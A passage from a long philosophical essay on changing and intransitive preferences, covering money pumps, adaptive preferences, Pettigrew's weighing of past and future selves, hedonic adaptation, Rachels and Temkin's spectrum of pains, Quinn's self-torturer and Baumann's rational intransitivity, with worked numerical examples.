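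Hammond's own example is a man considering whether to try an addictive drug. His first choice is to try it and then stop, his second is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to carry on. If he is naive, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he never starts, because he sees that he wouldn't stop.

Suppose we now offer the sophisticated man only two of the three outcomes at a time:

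- if the supply will run out before he can become addicted, he tries the drug and stops, which he prefers to abstaining;
- if anyone who starts is certain to become addicted, he abstains;
- if he has already started and can either stop or carry on, he carries on.

His choices form the cycle stopping ≻ abstaining ≻ addiction ≻ stopping. This looks like the pizza customer's cycle, but the man made the last choice after his tastes had changed. No unchanging good would explain all three choices, since he at first ranks stopping above addiction and later ranks it below.

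Sometimes a change of taste makes no practical difference. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated planning lead to the same plan for a single commodity, and an unchanging utility function can represent that plan. They point out that this also reduces the danger of a Dutch book. But it means we can't infer that someone's tastes are unchanging just because their behavior fits an unchanging utility function.

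### When improvements cannot go in a circle

If our tastes depend on how we live, it is hard to say whether a new way of living has made us better off. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod may still be useful if we know how it changes.

He answers that preferences need to be adaptive. Suppose your tastes have adjusted to a way of living, x, and you prefer another, y. Your preferences are adaptive if you still prefer y to x after your tastes have adjusted to y. For example, if you are used to living in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, you should still prefer Paris once you are used to living there. The gourmet's preferences are not adaptive, because he would stop preferring the ascetic's life once his tastes had adjusted to it.

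Adaptive preferences rule out cycles with two members but not longer ones. Von Weizsäcker shows this with an abstract example, which we can make concrete by using three lives.

| Tastes adjusted to being | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gourmet | Ascetic | Gourmet | Athlete |
| An ascetic | Athlete | Ascetic | Gourmet |
| An athlete | Gourmet | Athlete | Ascetic |

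This man never regrets his latest change. As an ascetic, he is still glad that he is no longer a gourmet. But he then wants to be an athlete, and after that a gourmet again, so the trader can still sell him pills.

Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if the person prefers each new situation to the previous one, judging by the tastes that the previous one gave him. To show that such a sequence can't return to its start, he needs more than adaptive preferences. He considers baskets of goods and adds three conditions:

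- *Continuity*: if someone prefers one basket to another, he still does after a small enough change in the baskets or in his tastes.
- *Non-satiation*: he always prefers a basket with more of every good.
- *Regularity*: take two goods and draw a curve through all the baskets he likes exactly as much as a given one. If his tastes change, the new curve through that basket is either the same as the old one or meets it nowhere else. (With more than two goods, he needs a further condition.)

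The general proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Let U(x, q) measure how well off someone is with basket x and tastes q, and let r(x) stand for the tastes he has once he is used to x. Assume that everyone gets the most out of a basket when he is used to it. If moving from x to y is an improvement, then

U(x, r(x)) < U(y, r(x)) ≤ U(y, r(y)).

The first step holds because he prefers y before his tastes adjust, and the second because he gets at least as much from y afterward. Each improvement therefore leaves him better off, so no series of them can return him to where he started.

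For a person like this, the one-level-deeper move works even though his tastes change. U(x, r(x)) gives every basket a single number, which we can treat as the amount of the underlying good. Von Weizsäcker also proves a converse. If improvement sequences never cycle, and a person's long-run purchases don't depend on his initial tastes, then some fixed function ranks the baskets so that he can reach a higher one from a lower one by a series of improvements.

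The short proof assumes that we can compare how well off someone is under different tastes. We have no agreed way to do this for the gourmet and the ascetic. Their choice also fits the general conditions badly, because we can't add a little more of everything to a life, as we can to a basket of goods.

Von Weizsäcker notes that eating reduces our demand for food for a while, but says we can deal with this by averaging over a day or some other period that includes a whole cycle. That leaves changes in preference that come from habit. He mentions that the Prussian kings had great difficulty getting their subjects to eat potatoes, which the subjects later preferred to other sources of calories.

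To recommend improvements, he also assumes that people would rather follow an improving path than stay where they are, even knowing their tastes will change along the way. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for smoking or drinking. Someone might accept each cigarette after getting used to the previous one, and still be right not to start smoking.

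Vanberg also worries about coercion. Suppose you prefer x to z, but a series of small improvements would lead you from x to z. On one reading of the theory, z is truly better for you, so an official could force you to take it now, as a parent might force a child to practice the piano. Vanberg points out that this fits badly with von Weizsäcker's own view that a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it.

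### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew accepts the Unchanging Utility Solution for ice cream but not for every change of values. He describes Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Her present values suit conservation fairly well. If she joins the police, she will probably come to care more about conformity, and her new values will suit police work slightly better than her present ones suit conservation.

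We could say that Aneri always wants a life she approves of at the time, in which case she should join the police. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she values now, because she would then have to accept any change in her values that made them easier to satisfy. The pill that made the gourmet content with his life raises the same worry.

Another of his characters, Chinara, badly wants to have written a novel, but knows she will stop caring once the book is finished. If we judge each moment by what she wants at that moment, writing the book brings her nothing, because she will have it only after she has stopped wanting it. Pettigrew thinks it could still be rational for her to write it.

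People also have preferences about which values to have. Someone who watches reality television may wish he enjoyed Virginia Woolf. Pettigrew objects to relying on these higher preferences because they can change too. In one of his cases, a person without children would like to be someone who wants them, but as a parent would like to be someone who doesn't. The gourmet has the same problem. He wishes he had an ascetic's tastes, but once he has them, he no longer wants them. Asking which of these higher preferences he would like to have only moves the problem up another level.

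Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. We multiply the utility each self gives an option by that self's weight, and add the results. The weights must total one.

Suppose the gourmet rates his own life 4 and the ascetic life 6, while the ascetic rates his own life 4 and the gourmet life 6. The results depend on how much weight each gives to his present self.

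| Weight on present self | Value of present life | Value of the other life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

If he gives his selves equal weight, the two lives tie, so he has no reason to pay for either pill. If he gives his present self a weight of 0.7, he prefers the other life after every pill, and a naive planner will keep buying them. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew favors giving more weight to selves whose outlook is close to the present one. Pettigrew's theory therefore doesn't guarantee an escape from the trader, though he also denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

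Burri's main criticism is that the theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality alone puts almost no limits on the weights a person gives to their present and later selves. Fernando can commit part of his pension to charity now, but knows that he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, since he is closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, but it leaves her to choose the weights that decide the matter.

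### Wanting now what you will want later

The condition from Tyre's thread, that you should already want whatever you can predict you will want, would limit these changes more directly.

The diner satisfies it, but only if we specify the time and circumstances. At seven he has reason to want to be hungry at nine, provided he has eaten by then and the kitchen is still open. He has no reason to want his hunger back at half past seven, when he is in the middle of dinner.

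Suppose a voucher for a free reset at nine will be worth $30 to the diner if the kitchen is open and nothing if it is closed, and he thinks there is a 90% chance it will be open. At seven he should value the voucher at 0.9 × $30 = $27. If he valued it at only $10, a trader could buy it from him for $12. At nine, with the kitchen open, the trader could sell it back to him for $29. The diner would have the voucher he started with and $17 less. Read and van Leeuwen's office workers, whose present hunger affected their choice of next week's snack, were vulnerable to similar trades.

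Pettigrew calls the parallel rule for beliefs the Reflection Principle. If you think it equally likely that tomorrow you will be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 65% confident today. He applies it to values through the example of Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that at 30 she will value an army career at 8.2 or at 1.8, so she values it now at the average, 5. She can expect to change her mind and still satisfy the condition, because she can't predict which way it will change.

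The gourmet can predict which way his wants will change. If he already wanted whatever he would want after the pill, he wouldn't buy it. But if he doesn't buy it, he will go on wishing he had. Pettigrew's Cheragh has the same difficulty. Writing her novel will raise her literary standards, and she will then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Her future wants depend on what she does, so she can't use the condition to work out what to want now.

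Another objection is that Hammond's man can predict he will want more of the drug once he has started, which seems to be a reason to stay away from it. The commenter who proposed the condition partly allows for this, and compares someone who sees such a conflict coming to a philosopher who distrusts his own reasoning and wants to improve it without giving up thinking.

The commenter also says that people who have already changed will think their earlier selves were wrong to resist, and that if they learn from this, they will come to agree with such changes in advance. That is plausible for someone who has learned to like opera by listening to it. It is less convincing for the ascetic, since the pill gave him his low opinion of his earlier self. Fernando's case is also in dispute, because the condition requires him to want the portraits now, while Pettigrew would have him stand by his present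 values.

### More than one utility function

Even without the condition, the man with the pills could protect himself by carrying a written rule against paying to return to any life he has paid to leave. He would buy one pill and then stop. His choices would depend on what he had done before as well as on the trader's offer.

A commenter in Tyre's thread made the more general point that a market can be impossible to exploit even when no single utility function describes it, although every trader in it has one. The commenter explains that this doesn't contradict the money-pump theorems, because those theorems assume an agent without internal state. The commenter also conjectures that, once we allow internal state, markets are the most general systems that nobody can exploit.

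A committee of two shows how this could work. Suppose the man always has a lover of food and a lover of simplicity inside him, and he makes a trade only if both agree. The lover of food refuses the pill that would make the man an ascetic. If he were already an ascetic, the lover of simplicity would refuse the pill that would make him a gourmet, so either way the trader sells him nothing.

We can't represent this by giving the two lives equal utility. If they were equal, an extra dollar would be enough to make either member switch. But each member may care about his way of life much more than a dollar, so both may still refuse.

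The committee works only because both members are present for every offer. In the original case, the first pill gets rid of the gourmet, so he can't object to the ascetic's purchase or remind him how the last round ended.

### Getting used to good dinners

Felt wellbeing also changes as people get used to things. Collins, in *The evolution of happiness*, summarizes the common view that the effects of a good event are normally short-lived and that happiness tends to fluctuate around a stable average. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation.

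*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, is the most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation. On a scale from 0 to 5, 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and a comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners also got less pleasure from ordinary activities such as eating breakfast. But 29 people paralyzed in accidents rated their happiness at 2.96, so they had not fully adapted. The study had no ratings from before the wins or the accidents, so it is hard to say how much anyone's happiness had changed.

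Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that adaptation is often incomplete. In 2004, Lucas and colleagues reported that Germans who lost their jobs did not, on average, return to their former level of life satisfaction, even after they found new work. In German and British surveys, Lucas (2007) found lasting drops in life satisfaction among people who became disabled.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) propose that happiness adapts because it is an instrument for comparing options. Happiness can't go above or below certain limits, and people can't detect very small differences in it. In their account, evolution therefore favors happiness that is sensitive to differences among the options people face. Their 2005 draft compares this to an eye adjusting to the dark.

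Suppose a forager must choose between two trees, which yield 52 and 48 pieces of fruit on average. Her happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she can't detect a difference smaller than 0.1. If her happiness rises steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, she can expect 0.52 from one tree and 0.48 from the other, so she can't tell which is better.

Suppose instead that her happiness is 1 when she gets at least 50 pieces and 0 when she gets fewer. If the yields follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, the better tree reaches 50 about 66% of the time and the worse one about 34%, a difference she can easily detect. Rayo and Becker prove that, in their basic model, a single step like this is the best possible form for happiness.

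Now she moves to a richer valley, where the trees yield 82 and 78. Both nearly always exceed 50, so she is delighted with either and can't tell them apart. If her benchmark moves up to 80, she can choose well again, but her average happiness is back where it was in the old valley, even though she has much more fruit. In Rayo and Becker's model, the benchmark depends on a person's own past results and on how well her peers are doing, so habits and envy come from the same process.

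The consequences for the diner depend on whether he wants the feeling itself or uses it to judge something else. If he wants only the feeling, his utility function stays the same and the benchmark affects how much of the feeling each dinner gives him, as in the three-dinner example. He should also count the effect on later meals. The second dinner gained him $10, so he should stop after one if the second would take more than $10 worth of enjoyment out of next week's suppers. A month of plain food might even be a worthwhile way to reset the benchmark slowly, if the next feast made up for it.

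If the diner wants good food and judges it by his pleasure, he can go wrong. After a year of superb dinners, he may feel no better than he did on bread and soup, and conclude that the cooking makes no difference. The forager would make the same mistake if she decided that the two valleys were equally rich.

In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) question more broadly whether welfare should be judged by how people feel. They argue that natural selection shaped our emotions solely to make us behave in ways that help us reproduce. That is a good reason not to assume that feelings measure welfare, but the diner can still want a feeling for its own sake, whatever made him capable of having it.

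### Burning down the house for roast pork

Our procedure for the diner was to find out what he wants for its own sake and then compare ways of getting it. The philosopher John Dewey rejected this order. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that we form our ends while considering the means, and revise them when we see what the means involve. He denied that we have a fixed list of final ends that we could settle beforehand.

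Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the owners burn their fingers on the roasted pigs and lick them. They enjoy the taste so much that they start building houses to burn down with pigs inside. Dewey argues that this is absurd only because it destroys a house for each dinner. If we could value an end without regard to the means, there would be nothing wrong with getting dinner this way.

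One reply is that the owners don't need new goals. They presumably valued their houses all along, and an oven would give them the same pork for less, so they fail the price test. When they build the oven, they have learned something about cooking, but their utility function over pork and houses can stay the same.

Dewey is more persuasive about people who find out what they want only by trying to get something else. Suppose the diner eats plain food on a month-long retreat so that he will enjoy his next feast more. By the end he has come to love the quiet, and he cancels the feast. We could say he has learned that quiet gives him more pleasure than food, just as, in Pettigrew's example, some new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. But this explanation doesn't work for the man with the pills, who would have to learn and unlearn the same thing every few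 minutes without any new evidence.

We can check whether the diner on retreat still wants pleasure by offering him a pill that gives the feeling of the quiet without the quiet itself. If he takes the pill and goes home, he wanted pleasure all along and has found a better source of it. If he refuses and stays, he now wants the quiet for its own sake, and the utility function we wrote for him at the restaurant is out of date.

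## When the underlying good does not form a single scale

The diner on retreat stopped wanting pleasure and began to want quiet. Most people want several such things at once, so their preferences can form a cycle even when what they want has not changed.

Suppose the diner is cooking for himself and values pleasure, nourishment and ease, each for its own sake. He scores each of three meals out of ten.

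| Meal | Pleasure | Nourishment | Ease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancakes | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Bean stew | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Cheese sandwich | 4 | 5 | 9 |

When he compares two meals, he chooses the one that wins on more of the three goods. Pancakes beat stew on pleasure and ease, stew beats the sandwich on pleasure and nourishment, and the sandwich beats pancakes on nourishment and ease. So he prefers

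pancakes ≻ stew ≻ sandwich ≻ pancakes.

This cycle has the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, with goods in place of voters. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, uses that structure to show that cycles can arise even when the value of each option stays fixed. The diner's cycle remains even though we have already looked beneath the diner's preferences and named everything the diner wants.

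His rule is bad, though, because it ignores how much a meal wins by. If the stew also cured an illness, and its nourishment score rose to 1,000, he would still choose the pancakes. He would do better to multiply each score by a weight for that good and add up the results.

| Weights on pleasure, nourishment, ease | Pancakes | Stew | Sandwich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
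| 1, 2, 1 | 18 | 26 | 23 |

Every meal now has a single number, so no choice of weights can produce a cycle. But each row has a different winner, and we need some reason to prefer one row to another.

The totals that equal weights give depend on how we score the meals, so equal weights aren't neutral. If the diner had scored pleasure out of twenty, equal weights would have given him the totals in the second row. We also can't infer the weights from his choices, because those choices form a cycle and no set of weights can produce one.

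We supposed that the diner values all three goods for their own sakes, so he has to decide for himself how much ease he would give up for a little more pleasure. Someone else could decide differently without making a mistake. Transitivity requires only that the diner's exchange rates be consistent across all three comparisons. If he valued the goods only as means to something else, we could discover how to weigh them. For example, if he liked easy meals only because they leave him time to read, and nourishing ones only because they keep him well enough to enjoy reading, we could ask how much enjoyment each good leads to.

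### A spectrum of pains

A diner who found these weights arbitrary and went back to caring only about how he feels might still have cyclic preferences, because feelings vary in both intensity and length, and people's preferences about those seem to cycle too.

Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes a list of 26 painful futures for one person from Rachels (1998):

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony;
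- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain;
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's;
- and so on, down to Z: 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain.

In a series of painful futures from A to Z, each lasts a hundred times as long as the one before and hurts slightly less. Each also seems worse than the one before, so by transitivity Z is worse than A. Yet Rachels thinks Z is better, because a mild pain, however long it lasts, is preferable to a year of agony.

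The philosopher Larry Temkin has put similar questions to lecture audiences for years. *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (Temkin, 2014) describes one lecture to about forty people. All of them preferred a pain to a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long. He then asked them to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. All but one chose the life without torture.

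These were informal polls, and people may agree less than the results suggest. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, discusses a parallel choice between saving one person from a grave harm and saving many people from smaller ones. The only relevant study he knew of found that a minority of respondents made both judgments that lead to a cycle.

If someone does make both judgments about pain, we can't help him by looking for a deeper feeling. With the hungry diner, we replaced "hungry" and "full" with how he felt. Rachels's futures already consist only of feeling, so we can only look for a better way to add it up.

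Suppose that A's pain has an intensity of 26, B's 25, and so on down to 1 for Z. If we multiply intensity by years, A contains 26 units of pain, B contains 2,500 and Z contains 10⁵⁰. This is a perfectly good utility function, but it ranks the year of agony above the mild pain. If we count only intensity, we can choose the mild pain, but we must also prefer a century of near-agony to a year of agony. No compromise between the two measures preserves every judgment. If Z is better than A, at least one of the 25 steps from A to Z must be an improvement, which means that a slightly milder pain is better there even though it lasts a hundred times as long.

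Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the steps might never reach mild pain, just as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. For example, if each step covered half the remaining distance from 26 to 13, the intensity would never fall below 13. Carlson replies that we can make all the steps the same size, as we did above. He adds that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities.

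We have a different reason to doubt the judgment about Z, which is that nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years. Voorhoeve cites research showing that people undervalue saving large numbers of people from harm, and he also cites John Broome's doubts about our intuitions in such cases. That research concerns numbers of people, but we are probably no better at judging large numbers of years.

### The self-torturer

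*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a case with smaller numbers. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. In the passage that White (2017) quotes, the man may try out different settings at the start of each week, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then stay there or go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down.

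He can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so each week he takes the money. At setting 1000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. Again we have no deeper good to appeal to. He cares about comfort and money, and every step seems to give him more money and the same comfort.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that the story is inconsistent. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the one before, setting 1000 is painless too. They suggest that their self-torturer, Alice, should keep a record of how she feels at each setting. She might feel no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11, and slight discomfort the rest of the time. She could easily miss this difference in a quick comparison, but the record lets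 her consider whether a one-point increase in the chance of slight discomfort at any moment is worth accepting for $10,000.

At least one step must cost her more than the $10,000 it pays. If she would pay more than $10 million to undo all thousand steps, and their costs add up, then they cost her more than $10,000 each on average.

Suppose that the first step does $40 worth of harm to her comfort, the second $80, the third $120, and so on. She should take the first 249 steps, be indifferent to the 250th, where the harm exactly equals the $10,000 she is paid, and refuse the rest. At setting 250 she has received $2.5 million for $1,255,000 worth of discomfort. At setting 1000 she would have received $10 million for just over $20 million worth. The 251st step can do $10,040 worth of harm, even though she can hardly notice it, because she will have to live with it for the rest of her life.

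*The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* reports that Quinn advises picking an acceptable stopping point and sticking to it. The paper points out that the usual theory of rational choice forbids this, because whatever setting the man stops at, he prefers the next one and can still have it. With the costs above, Alice doesn't need to resolve to stop, because at setting 250 she no longer wants to go on.

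An online post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), asks which setting would be best for the self-torturer. One commenter replied that if his preferences are intransitive, there is no best setting and no measurable strength of preference from which to calculate one. That commenter would reject our dollar figures, but would have to explain how the man could be $10 million worse off when no step had harmed him.

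The puzzle resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that Quinn's case does not depend on that paradox. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson says he thinks their argument fails.

### Ignoring what looks similar

Alice might admit that some steps make her feel slightly worse and still insist that none of them is bad enough to refuse $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is using a common shortcut, which they take from Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein:

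1. If one option is better in both respects, choose it.
2. If the options are similar in only one respect, ignore that respect and decide by the other.
3. If neither rule settles the matter, decide in some other way.

When Alice compares neighboring settings, the pain is similar, so she ignores it and decides by the money. Between 0 and 1000, neither the pain nor the money is similar, so she needs another rule, and she decides by the pain. Tversky's gamblers did much the same when they ignored small differences in the chance of winning.

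*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* applies this explanation to the pains that Rachels and Temkin describe. A and B are similar in intensity, so people decide by length. A and Z are not similar in either respect, and the agony seems to matter more.

The shortcut saves effort because Alice only has to compare pain with pain and money with money, without deciding how much pain $10,000 is worth. But the small pains she ignores add up to one she cares about a great deal, and Voorhoeve and Binmore expect rational people to revise their preferences once they see this.

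I find this convincing for the self-torturer. For Rachels's list, it gives us a reason to distrust the comparisons between neighbors, but no way to decide which of them to give up. Someone could also restore transitivity by keeping all of those comparisons and deciding that the mild pain is worse than the agony.

### Better compared with what

Temkin thinks people may be right to consider different things in different comparisons. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself, so we could give each outcome a score, and "better" would mean "has a higher score". On the Essentially Comparative View, which he thinks fits many of our ideals better, the features that matter can depend on the alternative. Perhaps we should multiply intensity by length when we compare A with B, but not when we compare A with Z. If so, A could be better than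 B, B better than C, and so on, without A being better than Z.

Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive. He now makes the weaker claim that transitivity conflicts with the two common judgments about pain, and that giving up any of the three would have serious drawbacks. He compares himself to a juggler who knows he must drop a ball but keeps catching each one as it falls.

Broome holds that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, because it means having more of something, just as "heavier than" means having more weight. Temkin replies that we can also use "better" to mean that, impartially and taking everything relevant into account, we have most reason to rank one thing above another. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what our reasons are, so we can't work it out from the meaning of the word.

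Even if Broome is right that betterness can't form a cycle, people can still have cyclic preferences, because they can prefer the worse of two things. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must not match the options' real value. Broome's view doesn't solve that person's problem, which is to find out which preferences are wrong.

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that Temkin's view of value gives us little reason to expect cycles. Temkin might mean only that outcomes don't have amounts of goodness. To show that this needn't lead to cycles, Handfield invents a relation in which one person is "more fleepish" than another if he is at least two inches taller. If their heights differ by less than that, neither is more fleepish. Nobody has an amount of fleepishness, but the relation is transitive.

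Temkin might instead mean that whether A is better than B can depend on what else is available. In that case, Handfield says, we should test transitivity on one menu at a time. When A, B and C are all available, their ranking may be transitive. Temkin gets his cycles by ranking A against B on one menu, B against C on another, and A against C on a third. We got a cycle from the bird in the same way, by combining rankings that depended on different expectations about tomorrow's food.

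Temkin fears that we would lose a useful method of choosing. Someone deciding among seven cars can compare them two at a time and discard the worse one, but this works only if the discarded car would still be worse than its rival with the other cars available. Handfield thinks this method matters less than having a transitive ranking on each menu, which ensures that at least one option is no worse than any other. He concedes that we may have to accept some pairs that can't be ranked. He prefers this to giving up transitivity, since many philosophers already accept such pairs, and someone who keeps what he has whenever he can't rank two options is much harder to exploit.

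But looking at one menu at a time doesn't remove the diner's cycle. With all three meals available, each still loses to another on two of the three goods. Handfield gives a similar example, in which one person is "more ertnog" than another if he is at least two inches taller or, when their heights are closer than that, if he is heavier. Three men who are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 180, 170 and 160 pounds form a cycle, which depends only on their own heights and weights. So comparative value is neither necessary nor sufficient for cycles. Muñoz draws the same lesson from majority rule, and asks whether anyone can find a less implausible rule that allows cycles.

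Voorhoeve has another way to combine comparative value with transitivity. Suppose we can save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Someone might save the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but save the one rather than the billions, because he thinks very slight impairments don't count when a life is at stake. Voorhoeve writes this into the outcomes:

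slight impairments that count ≻ considerable impairments ≻ death ≻ slight impairments that don't count.

This is a redescription, so it could run into Broome's emptiness problem. But under Voorhoeve's rule, a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Once we set that threshold, we can't change it for each choice. Someone with Rachels's list would need a similar rule about how mild a pain must be before its length stops counting against a year of agony.

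### A slice of pizza for $2

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some people with preference cycles are perfectly rational. His example is Fred, who gets hungry at work and sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4. He would like that much better, and the extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he heads for the spaghetti. Then he thinks of saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6, and changes his mind again for the same reason. Finally he compares the veal with the pizza. The $4 difference does matter to him, and he isn't that fond of veal, so he goes back to the pizza.

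Baumann gives numbers for how much each change is worth to Fred.

| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change is a gain. Baumann says that Fred is not at fault, because he cares about two things and his concern about money doesn't grow in proportion to the amount. Baumann is stricter with Kurt, who cares only about the taste of fruit and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, because he thinks preferences based on one criterion have to be transitive. He would therefore expect transitive preferences from a diner who cared only about pleasure and not about price.

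Adding up each column shows where Fred's cycle comes from. Changes fit a utility function over states only if they add up to zero over every round trip. The taste changes add up to zero, but the money changes add up to 0.797, because Fred counts paying $4 in two parts as a loss of 0.002 and getting the same $4 back as a gain of 0.799.

Fred can't explain this by saying that each extra dollar hurts more than the last. Even then, going from a $2 lunch to a $6 one would hurt exactly as much as going from $2 to $4 and then from $4 to $6. Baumann answers that options have no utility of their own, and that we can only compare them two at a time.

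But Fred presumably wants the money for something. Suppose he has $6 and would spend any $4 he had left on a coffee worth 0.799 to him. He can have the coffee only if he buys the pizza. If we set the value of the pizza's taste at zero, the pizza with the coffee is worth 0.799 to him, the saltimbocca 0.6 and the spaghetti 0.3. His preferences don't form a cycle, and he should buy the pizza. He was wrong to think that the first $2 hardly mattered, because spending it would have left him without enough for the coffee.

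Looking for the good underneath works here because money is only a means. Baumann could replace money with something Fred wants to avoid for its own sake, such as pain. But then Fred would be a self-torturer with three settings, and we could ask him the question Alice had to ask herself about the small pains.

Baumann also thinks that a money pump is no threat to Fred, because a rational person would refuse to trade once he saw what was happening. But the pump that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed works on people who see it coming. Baumann's other defense is that Fred would be blameless, since he can't avoid his cycle. But Fred can avoid it if he can work out what his money is for.

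One of Baumann's restrictions is also a problem. To avoid saying that something bad could be preferable to something good, he allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. Suppose Fred has a headache that makes every lunch less enjoyable by the same amount. The pizza is now worse than no lunch, but the saltimbocca is still worth having. The tastes and prices compare as they did before, yet Baumann must now say that Fred can't rationally prefer the pizza to the saltimbocca.

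### One experience for the whole universe

Fred can look past his money to what it will buy. In the LessWrong exchange about touring three cities, Wei Dai asked about a case where this is impossible. Suppose someone would rather fill the universe with experience A than B, B than C, and C than A. How would that person choose among them?

The participant who liked the idea of touring the cities replied that a person might want to rotate among the three experiences. That is sensible if rotation is possible, because it adds a fourth option that he may prefer to the other three. If only one experience can fill the universe, he has to choose from the original three.

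Whichever experience he picks, he prefers another, like the dean's candidate choosing once from all three contracts. He might resolve the cycle by examining what he likes about each experience. Perhaps A is the most intense, B the calmest and C the most varied, and he has been preferring whichever of two experiences is better on most of these qualities, as the diner did with his three meals. In that case he needs to decide how much each quality matters. Or he may have ignored small differences between neighboring options, as Alice did. But if he values each experience simply for what it is like, and hasn't overlooked anything, he has no deeper good by which to rank them.

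Handfield would stop comparing pairs and rank the three options with all of them available. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* similarly argues that there are several ways to choose the best option in a spectrum, and that none of them depends on whether "better than" is transitive. Baumann doubts that anyone can compare three things except in pairs, and he would tell the person to just pick one.

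That advice is reasonable for lunch, because Fred can have the spaghetti tomorrow. But someone who picked A for the whole universe would still prefer C and could not choose again.
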